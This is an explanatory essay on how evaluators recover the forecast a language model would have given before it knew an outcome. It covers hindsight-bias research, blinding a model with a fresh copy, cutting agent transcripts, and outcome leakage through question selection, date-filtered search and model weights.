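# Recovering what a language model would have predicted before it knew the outcome

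## Which earlier prediction is meant, and what would count as recovering it?

A language model is a program that takes a prompt and computes which words are likely to come next. It does this using a large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted by training on a huge body of text. Given a question about a future event, it can also return a probability as a forecast. Researchers mostly test these forecasts on past events, since waiting for new ones takes months or years. But the model may already have information about how those events turned out. Evaluators therefore want the pre-outcome prediction, which is the probability or answer the model would have given without that information. They need the same thing when they test how well a model can predict its own performance. For example, to test whether a model could have predicted that it would fail a programming task, they need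 the estimate it would have made before it was given the failed attempt.

Suppose an evaluator gives a model a news report that a legislature passed a bill on Tuesday, then asks what probability of passage the model would have given on Monday. The model replies 80%. There are several figures that answer could be checked against, and they can differ widely.

### The prompt and the weights

In this example the outcome is in the prompt, so the evaluator can delete the news report and ask the same model the question again. But the training data may also have included the result of the vote, in which case the outcome is stored in the model's weights and deleting the report from the prompt does not remove it.

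Outcomes get into a model's weights because training text includes many accounts written after the event. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) points out that the text often contains both an original news story and later articles on how the market reacted, so a model can learn the two as a pair. Its example is a July 2020 headline about Kodak's shares tripling on a loan to make drug ingredients. A model asked to predict from the headline alone what the shares did next is probably recalling the answer. *HindsightBench* (2026), a procedure for auditing models for this problem, describes a model that is given the economic data for September 2008, told that it is now September 2008, and asked to propose trades. The prompt doesn't reveal what followed, but the model can still use what it learned about it in training.

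Editing the prompt removes an outcome stated there, but an outcome stored in the weights requires a different model, different questions or a change to the weights, unless an instruction can make the model set aside what it learned.

Whether a model's weights can hold an outcome depends on its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain no text. Developers usually state a cutoff, but the stated date is only a guide to where usable knowledge ends, so *HindsightBench* estimates a "behaviorally effective" cutoff by testing the model on the task in question. The date of the outcome can also be unclear. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), an audit of forecasts about cancer trials, notes that the day results go online is not the day the outcome became knowable. A trial can collapse, and people can write about it, well before anyone posts the results.

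### Three things "would have predicted" can mean

Let f(w, x) be the probability that a model with weights w gives on prompt x. The prompt contains the question about the bill and the background an evaluator wants to allow, but not the news that the bill passed.

The prompt counterfactual is f(w, x): what the same model, with the same weights, answers when the outcome is absent from its prompt.

The training counterfactual is f(w′, x), where w′ are the weights that the same training would have produced from the same text with everything that reveals the outcome removed.

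The recorded forecast, f(w₀, x₀), is a prediction that a model made and somebody stored before the vote. Here w₀ and x₀ are the weights and prompt used that day.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bill passed in May and the model's training text runs to August. With the news report deleted, the model gives 97%, because its training text covered the vote. A model trained the same way but without that coverage would have given 70%. A log from the Monday before the vote shows that an earlier version of the model, using that morning's newspapers, gave 55%. Each figure correctly answers a different question. The 97% describes how the present model behaves when nobody tells it the result, but it is worthless as a measure of foresight. The 70% is the relevant figure for judging the present model's forecasting ability. The 55% is a prediction actually made before the vote, but by an older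 model with different information. The 80% that the present model gave when asked is wrong by 17, 10 or 25 percentage points, depending on which of these figures the evaluator wanted.

If the training text ended earlier, in April, it would contain no coverage of the vote to remove, so w′ and w would be the same and the prompt counterfactual would equal the training counterfactual. If the stored forecast also came from these weights and this prompt, all three would agree, apart from random variation between sampled answers. Much of the appeal of questions that resolve after a model's cutoff is that they seem to remove this ambiguity.

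The prompt counterfactual is the easiest for an evaluator to obtain, because it takes only one more run of the model. Christian and Mazor (2026) emphasize this advantage in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They study decisions such as loans and promotions, where the information to leave out is a person's race or gender, but the same logic applies here. A blinded copy, which is a fresh run of the model on a prompt without the biasing information, shows what the model would have decided in that individual case. No experiment on a person can do this, because nobody can produce a second copy of the person who never learned the fact.

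A recorded forecast is easy to look up if it exists, but it can't be created afterwards. The training counterfactual is harder to recover, because retraining a large model for one bill is impractical and the definition doesn't fully settle which text to leave out. Coverage of the vote clearly has to go, but it is less clear whether to remove a July article on how the new law is working, or a profile of the minister who resigned over it. Two training runs on identical text can also produce slightly different weights, so the training counterfactual is probably better treated as a narrow range of answers than as one exact number.

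### Backtests and the Brier score

A backtest tests forecasting on past questions whose outcomes the evaluator already knows. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the field depends on backtests. Asking about the real future is the cleaner method, but the answers arrive too slowly for anyone who has to compare models now. Backtests are quick, but newer models have later training cutoffs, so the most capable models tend to have the fewest past questions whose outcomes were not in their training data.

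The usual measure of success is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way, so 0.25 is a natural baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing.

Knowledge of outcomes can look like skill in this score. Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data run to around the end of that year, scored 0.136, better than the 0.204 of GPT-5.1, which has a September 2024 cutoff. On later questions, whose outcomes neither model could have seen, DeepSeek was if anything slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21. Better judgement therefore seems an unlikely explanation for its lead on the late-2024 questions. Most of that lead looks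 like leakage, in which information about the outcome reaches a prediction that is supposed to be made without it. Some may be recency, the legitimate advantage of having read more about the months just before an event.

### What people do when they try to un-know an outcome

Psychologists have studied the human version of this problem, called hindsight bias, for half a century. People who know an outcome tend to overstate how likely they would have judged it beforehand. The classic experiments date from 1975 and are reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

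Baruch Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage with a final sentence stating the outcome, which was different for each group, so most of the stated outcomes were false. All the students then gave a probability for each outcome "in the light of the information appearing in the passage". In one run of the Gurkha case, students who were told no outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Across all the materials there were 24 such comparisons, and in every one the students told an outcome gave it a higher probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

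By itself, this need not be an error. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Four draws with replacement produce two of each, so the sensible probability of blue on the fifth draw is 50%. The fifth ball is blue, which is evidence about the urn, so the sensible probability of blue is now higher (4/7, or about 57%, for someone who began with every mix equally likely). Similarly, a bill's passage is evidence about the legislature, and a forecaster may reasonably conclude that the bill had been more likely to pass than it seemed. But the pre-outcome prediction is the answer to "what would you have said on Monday?", not to "how likely was it, given all we now know?"

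In Fischhoff's second experiment, eighty students read passages with endings attached and had to "answer as you would have had you not known what happened". They still rated the stated outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who had not been given an ending, which was not significantly less than the 10.8 points in the first experiment. In a third experiment, students had to guess the answers of other students who did not know the ending, and the difference was 8.7 points. The students either did not notice how the ending had affected their judgement or could not undo the effect.

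Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, an overview of the field, describe the success of such warnings as limited. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Hindsight bias*, recounts an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski in which people judged whether a city was negligent for not posting a watchman on a drawbridge. Of those who knew that a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent. Of those who were also instructed to avoid hindsight bias, 56% did. Yudkowsky concludes, "You have to write down your predictions in advance."

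Attempts to replicate these well-known studies have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success from 2021 and failures from 2024 and 2025. The successful replication had 890 participants and found a sizeable effect (a standardised difference of 0.60). It repeated the second experiment, which is the closest to the request in the bill example.

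### Two designs, and where tests on models fit

All three of Fischhoff's experiments compare different people. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) calls a study a hypothetical design if one group learns the outcome and has to answer as if it had not, while another group never learns it. In a memory design, each person answers before learning the outcome and tries to recall that answer afterward. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) illustrates both designs with the number of keys on a piano. In the memory design, someone guesses 50, learns that the answer is 88, and later recalls having said 80. In the hypothetical design, someone learns straight away that the answer is 88 and supposes that she would have said 80, whereas people who do not know the answer say around 50.

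Fischhoff and Beyth ran the original memory study. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students in Israel gave probabilities for fifteen possible results of each trip, such as his meeting Mao. Between two weeks and several months afterwards, they had to reproduce their own figures. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered higher probabilities than they had given. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to these answers, on which an original probability of 0% corresponded to a remembered probability of 54%.

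Most tests on language models follow the hypothetical design. Christian and Mazor, for example, asked what the model would have decided had it not known a person's race and gender. Another version is simulated ignorance, in which the model is told to answer as if it knew nothing after a given date. When the outcome is given in the prompt, a copy of the model that hasn't seen it can serve as the control, in place of the people who never heard the outcome in human studies. This is a better control than psychologists have with human subjects, because the copy has the same weights. That control isn't available when the outcome is in the weights, since every copy has learned it. Li and colleagues therefore had to compare different questions, some resolved before the models' cutoffs and some after.

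The memory design carries over less well. A stored forecast can serve as the earlier answer, but a model in a new conversation does not ordinarily remember making it. Unless the old log is in the prompt or was in the training text, the model can only reconstruct the forecast. Some of Fischhoff and Beyth's students could not remember their forecasts either, and the instructions told them to give the probability they would have given.

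Models don't necessarily err in the same direction as people. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, found that when GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were told to set a disclosed outcome aside, their answers were on average slightly lower than their own foresight answers.

### When a recovered prediction is faithful

An average of that sort can make a method look accurate even when it gets individual questions badly wrong, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, given two events that both happened, a method might assign the higher probability to the one the model had originally thought less likely.

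| | True earlier forecast | Recovered forecast | Brier score, true | Brier score, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event A | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Event B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The recovered forecasts have the right mean and the right mean Brier score, but each one is off by 0.4. Anyone who used them to tell which event had surprised the model would get the answer backwards.

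This applies to every score that adds up over forecast–outcome pairs, not only the Brier score. Shuffling the forecasts among the events that happened, and separately among those that did not, leaves the collection of pairs unchanged. It therefore changes neither these scores nor the calibration curve (the plot of how often events happen at each level of forecast probability). Showing that a method has recovered the original predictions requires having those predictions, because comparing forecasts with outcomes cannot show it, however many questions are used.

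A recovered prediction is a faithful baseline if it matches the pre-outcome prediction on each question, not only on average. If pᵢ is the true earlier forecast on question i and rᵢ is the recovered one, the right measure of error is the mean of |rᵢ − pᵢ|, which is 0.4 in the table. The mean of rᵢ − pᵢ is zero there because positive and negative differences cancel. In practice, the mean absolute difference will rarely be zero, because a model may give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice. A sensible standard is that the recovered forecasts should differ from the true ones by no more than two runs of the true forecasts differ from each other.

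The two kinds of agreement can differ in practice. In one of Christian and Mazor's conditions, race and gender no longer had a detectable systematic effect on the models' decisions, but the individual answers were further from the blinded copy's than they had been with no intervention. They could see this only because they had the blinded answers to compare with. For an outcome that a model learned in training, there is usually no equivalent. A method therefore has to be tested on questions where the true forecast is available, and using it on other questions assumes that it works there too.

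## When the outcome is in the prompt, can the model ignore it, or must it be deleted?

If the prompt states the outcome, an evaluator can either tell the model to ignore it or delete it and run the model again. The rerun can also be used to check whether the instruction worked, because it shows what the same model produces without the information. Christian and Mazor compared the two methods in detail, but the information they hid was a person's race and gender and, in a second experiment, which party to a dispute was the user, so their results apply to forecasting only by analogy. They also tested older models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is small and has downloadable weights, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Neither is close to the current frontier.

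### Telling the model to ignore a fact

The first experiment used 65 scenarios in which somebody must make a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship. A "yes" always favours the person. Christian and Mazor wrote each scenario for two genders and four races, giving 65 × 2 × 4 = 520 prompts, identical except for those details and the matching grammar. Another 65 prompts left out race and gender and used "they". The answers to these 65 are the blinded answers, and each of the other 520 answers can be compared with the blinded answer to the same scenario.

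The measure was the log-odds of "yes", ln(P(yes)/P(no)), measured in logits. At 0 logits, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and each additional logit multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7. A shift of 1.34 logits would raise the probability of "yes" from 50% to 79%, and a shift of 3.85 would raise it to 98%. Because the scale has no upper limit, a large difference in logits does not always mean a different decision. At both 5 and 9 logits, the probability of "yes" is above 99%.

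These are the average distances from the blinded answer, ignoring direction:

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B (logits) | GPT-4.1 (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Rewrite the scenario first, in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |
| Answer as "if you didn't know" | 5.46 | 9.24 |

With every instruction, the answers were further from the blinded ones than they were with no instruction. The gap was largest for "if you didn't know", which is also the closest to what an evaluator would ask about a forecast.

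The instructions reduced the average differences between groups, but not to zero. Both models still favoured Black people under the first three instructions (not to discriminate, to ignore race and gender, and to answer as if they didn't know them). The instructions also changed the answers in ways that had little to do with race or gender. Qwen became much more likely to say "yes" when asked what it would have decided without knowing, especially where its blinded answer was "no". Some corrections also overshot. In one scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants by 0.67 logits by default, but female applicants by 1.95 when it had to estimate what it would have decided without knowing their gender.

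Some of this distance may come from the wording of the instruction rather than a failure to set the facts aside. Asking a model to imagine what it would have decided, instead of asking it to decide, might change its answer even when there is nothing to ignore. Adding the same words to the prompts that never mentioned race or gender would test this. The models also had to answer in a single word, without reasoning first. Newer models might do better on a test that fixed either problem, but the answers in the table still can't substitute for the blinded ones.

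### Why rewriting the prompt in the same conversation fails

A natural improvement is to have the model redact the scenario and then answer the redacted version. Christian and Mazor asked for this redaction but inserted the correct text as the model's reply, so that a faulty rewrite couldn't explain the result. They then told the model to imagine it had never seen the original and to consider only the redacted scenario.

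This removed the detectable average effect of race and gender, but individual answers still differed from the blinded ones by 3.81 and 7.25 logits. GPT-4.1 had shifted too far toward "yes" and Qwen too far toward "no".

A language model computes its answer from everything in the conversation, which here meant the original scenario, the request to rewrite it, the clean version and the instruction to forget. Adding a redacted version to a prompt leaves the original available to the model, even with an instruction to forget it.

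### Showing the model its blinded copy's answer

Christian and Mazor next gave the models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returns the reply. They call this a self-call. The models did not use it often. When told to answer as if they didn't know, GPT-4.1 made a self-call in 35% of cases and Qwen in 8%. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 made one in 24% of cases and Qwen in 30%.

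The prompts the models wrote for their copies were also imperfect. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender, but it left gendered pronouns in 33% of its self-calls under the "ignore" instruction and 18% under "if you didn't know". For Qwen the figures were 78% and 65%. Some self-calls described the scenario but left out the question, as though the copy had access to the rest of the conversation.

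To test how a model uses a properly blinded answer, the researchers wrote the self-call themselves, with the right details removed, and inserted a "yes" or "no" as the copy's reply. Both models mostly gave the same answer as the copy. Their answers were closer to the blinded ones than they had been with no instruction, and no significant bias for or against any group remained.

The second experiment tested the same idea on 60 disputes, over things like dirty dishes, a shared backyard or an inheritance. Each prompt contained both parties' accounts in full. For each dispute, the prompts differed only in the order of the accounts and which one was labelled as the user's, which gave 240 prompts in total. With no instruction, labelling a position as the user's raised support for it by 16.10 logits in Qwen and 9.34 in GPT-4.1. Qwen's preference for the user's position stayed above 11 logits under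 every instruction. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic (not to side with users just to please them) reversed its preference, to 5.94 logits against the user.

Blinding these prompts meant replacing "my side" and "their side" with arbitrary labels, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 deferred to the blinded copy's answer in 79% of the cases where it was shown that answer. It deferred more often when the copy had sided with the user (83%) than when it had sided with the other party (76%). Qwen showed the same tendency, with rates of 94% and 89%, but the paper also gives its overall rate as 85%, which is inconsistent because it is lower than both.

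Christian and Mazor interpret the difference as deliberate favouritism, since the model saw the unbiased answer and departed from it. That may be too strong, because the word "me" was still in the prompt and could have pulled the answer towards the user without anything like a decision to override. Either way, an evaluator should use the blinded copy's answer directly rather than pass it back through a model that knows the outcome.

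### Tests with outcomes and later data

Work that puts actual outcomes in the prompt is newer and less uniform. In *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning* (2026), Misaki Matsuura and colleagues studied models that see data from later in a patient's course. According to Jhang, their comparisons of clinical timelines show shifts consistent with hindsight. In law, Nakayashiki reports in *Lessons from Luck* (2026) that Guilherme Almeida and colleagues repeated an earlier study of how hindsight affects judgements of responsibility and found much larger effects in language models than in people.

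Jhang's own experiment is close to the bill example and used recent models. It used 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible consequences. In separate conversations, a model estimated how likely each consequence was, first with no outcome given and then after being told that one of them had happened. In the second case, it was instructed to set the outcome aside and judge "from the situation alone". A third version disclosed the outcome and asked the model to reconstruct the same estimate, but without the instruction to set the outcome aside.

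With the instruction, the reconstructed estimates were lower on average than the foresight estimates. The gap was at least 1.23 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.84 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 0.29 and 2.42 for Gemini 3.8 Flash at its low and high settings (these are the lower ends of the statistical intervals). Leaving out the instruction raised Sonnet's estimates by 3.93 points and Gemini's at the high setting by 0.85. So the instruction has an effect, and it may push the estimates down too far. Jhang does not identify a cause, and notes that the situations come from a public dataset that the models may have seen.

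This result is more favorable to instructions than Christian and Mazor's, but the two measure different things. Jhang reports average signed shifts, in which opposite errors cancel out, whereas Christian and Mazor report average distances, which count every error. Jhang's findings therefore suggest that some current models can avoid the overall hindsight bias that people show, but they don't show that a reconstructed forecast can be trusted on any particular question.

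The reconstructions also depended on the form of the answer. When Jhang asked Gemini, at its high setting, for five weighted estimates instead of a single number, the average shift rose by 4.53 points. An evaluator who relies on instructions therefore has to account for details such as the answer format.

### When the outcome returns as a lesson

Some agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, save written lessons for later tasks. If a sound decision fails by bad luck, the agent may save a lesson against repeating it, and the outcome then enters a later prompt as advice. Nakayashiki tested this with 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records, each of which could be done with either of two tools. The better tool had succeeded in 80–93% of its last few hundred runs and the worse one in 50–70%.

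A scripted agent chose one of two tools, and the researcher assigned the run a success or a temporary failure. A model then wrote a lesson about the run, using instructions adapted from a published memory system called ReasoningBank. In a fresh session, the same model saw the lesson, the result of the last run and the full record of both tools, and named the tool it would use next. Because the model could see the record, the lesson gave it no new observation. The 11 models tested gave 90,084 valid answers.

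After the better tool failed by chance, models given the lesson about that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. The rate was 0.4% when the lesson was replaced with either an irrelevant note or a lesson the model had written about a successful run. The failure lesson seems to have had its effect in combination with the report of the failure, since models given the same lesson when the last run had succeeded chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no effect, perhaps because the record contained such clear evidence against choosing it again.

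Some of the 11.6% may be rational, because a failure an hour ago may mean that a tool is broken. In half of the tasks, the record included an explicit statement that failures were independent one-off events. The lesson still had an effect of 4.2 percentage points in those tasks after allowing for the effect of the reported result itself, compared with 18.1 points in the other half.

After reading a failure lesson, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 27.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose it. One of Opus's lessons included the line "one failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)".

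Nakayashiki also tested an instruction much like "ignore the outcome", which told the writer to judge whether the decision was "sound given only what was known before the outcome". This cut the overall rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. The rate fell from 12.5% to zero for Gemini 3.8 Flash but rose from 16.9% to 18.4% for Mistral Large 4. A different instruction, which was worded the same way after successes and failures and let the writer say that nothing needed to change, cut the overall rate to 3.1%.

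The experiment measured choices rather than recovered probabilities, but it gives little reason to assume that an instruction that works for one model will work for another. Nakayashiki never showed a model a lesson without also reporting the result of the last run, so the effect of a lesson on its own is unknown. But a lesson can reveal the result, as Opus's mention of "one failure" does, so an evaluator who deletes the outcome should delete such lessons too.

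### Cutting an agent's transcript

An agent's transcript records its instructions, its messages, the commands it ran and the results that came back. Suppose an agent writes a fix for a bug and submits it, and a set of hidden tests then rejects it. An evaluator wants to know what chance of success the agent would have given the fix before the tests ran. The procedure, which can be called a prompt ablation, is short:

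1. Find the first place where the result of the tests appears, and cut the transcript after the last step before it.
2. In a fresh session with the same model and settings, supply what remains and ask for the probability that the fix will pass.
3. Repeat this several times, each time in a new session.
4. Average the answers, and report their spread and the number of runs.

The prediction we recover depends on where we cut the prompt. Cutting just before the tests recovers the agent's confidence in this particular fix, while cutting before it wrote any code recovers its confidence that it could do the task at all. If the agent ran its own tests before the cut and saw them fail, those results belong in the prompt because the agent already had that evidence.

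Cutting the transcript off before the result is safer than redacting the result throughout, because later text can reveal it without stating it. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) deleted the names of diagnoses from case notes written after the diagnosis, but the notes still made diagnosis much easier for language models.

Text written after the outcome can appear early in the transcript. An agent's memory files may contain the kind of lessons Nakayashiki studied. Some providers also automatically shorten long conversations by replacing earlier parts with a summary, which may mention the result if it was written after the tests. In these cases, the evaluator needs the original log, or at least the version from before the tests.

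Replacing the prompt with a short summary that leaves out the result is not enough, because a writer who knows how the task ended can pass on a good deal of information by choosing what to mention. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026), a study of medical diagnosis, GPT-5.5 chose the most useful facts after seeing a complete case without the correct diagnosis. A fresh session that read the opening information and the top three chosen facts made the right diagnosis in 73.5% of 181 cases. When the model had to request evidence without knowing what it would find, it was right in 33.1% of cases after three requests. Much of that gap may reflect poor requests, and some requests returned nothing new. But even when the number of facts was made equal, the facts chosen in hindsight led to the right diagnosis in 63.0% of cases.

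The agent's own later estimates must be deleted too. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, asked Qwen3-8B for the risk that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They kept the patient's current data fixed and changed only the earlier risk estimate in the prompt. Changing it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by an average of 26.2 percentage points. Instructions meant to stop the model from anchoring on the earlier figure did not restore reliable updating. Suppose an agent remarks, after its tests fail, that its fix had only a 20% chance of working. If that remark stays in the transcript, it could distort the recovered forecast even after the test results are deleted.

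Estimates that the agent made before the cut should stay in the prompt, because the agent could see them at the time. Removing them would give a fresh assessment of the work, not the one the agent would have made at that point. But the answer from one rerun should never appear in the prompt for the next, or the runs will no longer be independent.

Several runs are necessary because models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Even with that randomness set to zero, Christian and Mazor found that GPT-4.1's probabilities varied substantially from call to call, and they averaged 50 calls for each figure. In an invented example, ten reruns of the bug-fix question give 55, 60, 60, 65, 70, 70, 70, 75, 80 and 85%. The mean is 69% and the standard deviation is about 9 points. The uncertainty in the mean is 9/√10, or about 3 points.

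The 3 points measure how precisely the evaluator knows the average forecast, and the 9 points measure how far a single forecast typically falls from that average. Both matter when judging another method. If an instruction to ignore the outcome gives 74% on one attempt, that is well within the normal variation, but if it averages 74% over a hundred attempts, it is probably a little off.

### Why deletion works, and what it leaves in the weights

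Running the same weights w on the cut transcript, which is the prompt x, directly computes the prompt counterfactual, f(w, x). The method is correct by construction in the sense that nothing is left to estimate apart from random variation.

A model told to ignore the outcome still answers a prompt containing x, the outcome and the instruction. Its answer equals f(w, x) only if it can work out how it would have responded to x alone. Christian and Mazor doubt that larger models will solve this, because a more complex model also has a more complex model to simulate. Their argument is plausible but not conclusive, since a model might learn to predict its own answers without reproducing every step behind them. However, there is usually no reason to rely on this ability when the model can be rerun on x alone.

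The guarantee holds only if the rerun uses w and x. The provider may have updated or withdrawn the model since the original run. The stored transcript may also lack some of what the agent had available, such as private reasoning that the provider does not release. In these cases the rerun still excludes the test result, but its forecast comes from a slightly different model or prompt.

Deleting the outcome from the prompt doesn't remove anything the model learned in training. If the hidden tests rejected the fix yesterday and the model's training ended months ago, the model can't have learned the result, so rerunning it on the cut transcript gives the forecast the evaluator wants. But if the task comes from a public benchmark, the model may have read the correct solution during training, so it may recognize that a fix is wrong even with the test result deleted.

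A crude test of whether the model remembers the outcome from training is to remove nearly everything else from the prompt too. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* uses prompts that give a company and a date but no news, so if the model predicts which way the share price will move, the answer has to come from its training. *HindsightBench* asks for an economic outcome 20 times, giving only the date. It also compares the answers with what happened, because a model with no memory of the event may still guess. If the model is right much more often than it would be by guessing, that is a warning that deleting the outcome from the prompt does not produce a real forecast. Failure to recall the outcome is weaker evidence that the model doesn't know it, since a fuller prompt might bring back something that a bare date does not.

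## What clues to the outcome remain after it has been deleted?

Even after a stated outcome is deleted, some of the remaining prompt may depend on how things turned out. Evaluators usually pick their questions after the event, and they may supply documents written, edited or selected after it. Names and dates, even authentic ones, can also give the outcome away by leading the model to what it learned about the event in training.

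### Questions chosen after the event

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe a problem they call logical leakage. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. An evaluator running a backtest in 2025 can include the question because she died in 2022. But she would not have turned 100 until 2026, so a model that infers the question was resolved by 2025 can rule out "yes" without any information about her health.

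Collecting only questions that have already resolved can give away their answers. In an invented example, 100 questions are about whether various events will happen before 2036, and each event has a 30% chance. Thirty of the events will happen, fifteen of them before the evaluator collects the questions in 2026. Only those fifteen questions have a known answer by then, because none can resolve to "no" until 2036. On those fifteen, a forecaster who correctly gave each event 30% gets a Brier score of 0.49, while one who gave every event 100% gets a perfect score of 0.

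Paleka and colleagues looked for such questions in existing benchmarks. In a 2024 set by Danny Halawi and colleagues, at least 3.8% had resolved before their deadline, including one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In a later set by Zhengwei Tao and colleagues, the share was at least 10%. Paleka and colleagues propose using a question only if the evaluator could by now have verified every possible answer. This rule excludes the Queen Elizabeth question in 2025 and the Sudan question until 2036. It leaves a smaller set of questions, with fewer long-range ones.

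That rule does not help with questions written from news reports after the event, because news mostly covers things that happened. One such question, from a set by Hui Dai and colleagues, asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask this beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in the set are too specific in this way, though they call the estimate subjective.

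They also trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to answer such questions without any news to read. On questions with four options, it chose the right one up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The model predates the events, so it had probably learned patterns in how the questions were written. On yes-or-no questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, it was right only 55% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding copies of the news questions, altered to resolve the other way, partly fixes the problem, but many of these copies are still questions nobody would have asked.

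The choice of questions can also reveal the outcome when an evaluator tests a model's predictions about its own work. If the evaluator asks only about bug fixes that failed their hidden tests, a model that notices the pattern can lower its estimates of success without looking at the code. Including fixes that passed removes this clue.

### Search results from after the forecast date

Many forecasting systems can search the web, so a backtest has to keep them from finding pages written after the forecast date. The usual method is the search engine's date filter. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. They set the cutoff to the day each question opened, collected around 100 pages per question, and had a language model grade the pages for later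 information. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained a major clue from after that day. At least one page gave the answer outright for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

One question, from November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filtered search returned a missile database first published in 2017 but since updated with launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text was harmless, but whose list of related articles mentioned a launch in December 2023. Checking the date printed on a page isn't enough either, since a page returned for a question about NATO gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. An omission can also reveal the answer. A CNN timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war,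 which settles a 2021 question about whether there would be one by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b pages from the Google search for 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.108 with pages that contained a major clue or the answer. They had chosen these questions because the search had returned a page revealing the answer, so the difference shows how much a leak helps when there is one, not how much leaks inflate the score in a typical backtest. Older questions are at greater risk because their pages have had longer to change. About 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025.

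The damage also depends on the search tool and on the model using it. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 1.65% of the search results in a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater leaked later information. Removing everything that an automated checker flagged only changed the system's Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. But when they ran gpt-oss-120b in the same system on another set of questions, 17% of its news queries leaked, affecting 57% of the questions. They dismissed its score, the best of any model they tried, as a "mirage".

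A search engine can leak information even if every page is authentic and unchanged, because its ranking may reflect what became important later. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018. The Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently in the results, although it only became famous during the Covid-19 pandemic. They can't prove that later events influenced the ranking, but it seems likely.

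Filtering out every page with later information can also remove misleading evidence that a forecaster at the time would have had to deal with. An article may have pointed towards the wrong answer before somebody updated it, and the model in the backtest doesn't have to deal with that earlier version.

### A frozen archive

Searching a stored archive instead of the live web avoids most of these problems. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on resolved questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The models could search a fixed archive of about 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. Each market had a cutoff t₀, the earlier of the day before the market closed and the last day of the archive, and every search and lookup returned only text created before t₀. The market price at t₀ also gives a human forecast to compare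 with the model's. Eight of the nine models had better Brier scores with the archive than without it. Qwen3-32B had the largest relative improvement, from 0.234 to 0.179.

The archive controls only what a model can retrieve, not the outcomes stored in its weights, although the paper's abstract presents the method as closing both routes for leakage, retrieval and training. Ye and colleagues handle leakage from training by testing only models older than the markets, and they describe retraining on older text as complementary to their approach. A newer model might have been trained on text that reveals how these markets turned out, so testing it would require newer markets. The test would also require newer Reddit posts, because the archive stops in January 2026 and becomes less useful the later a market opens.

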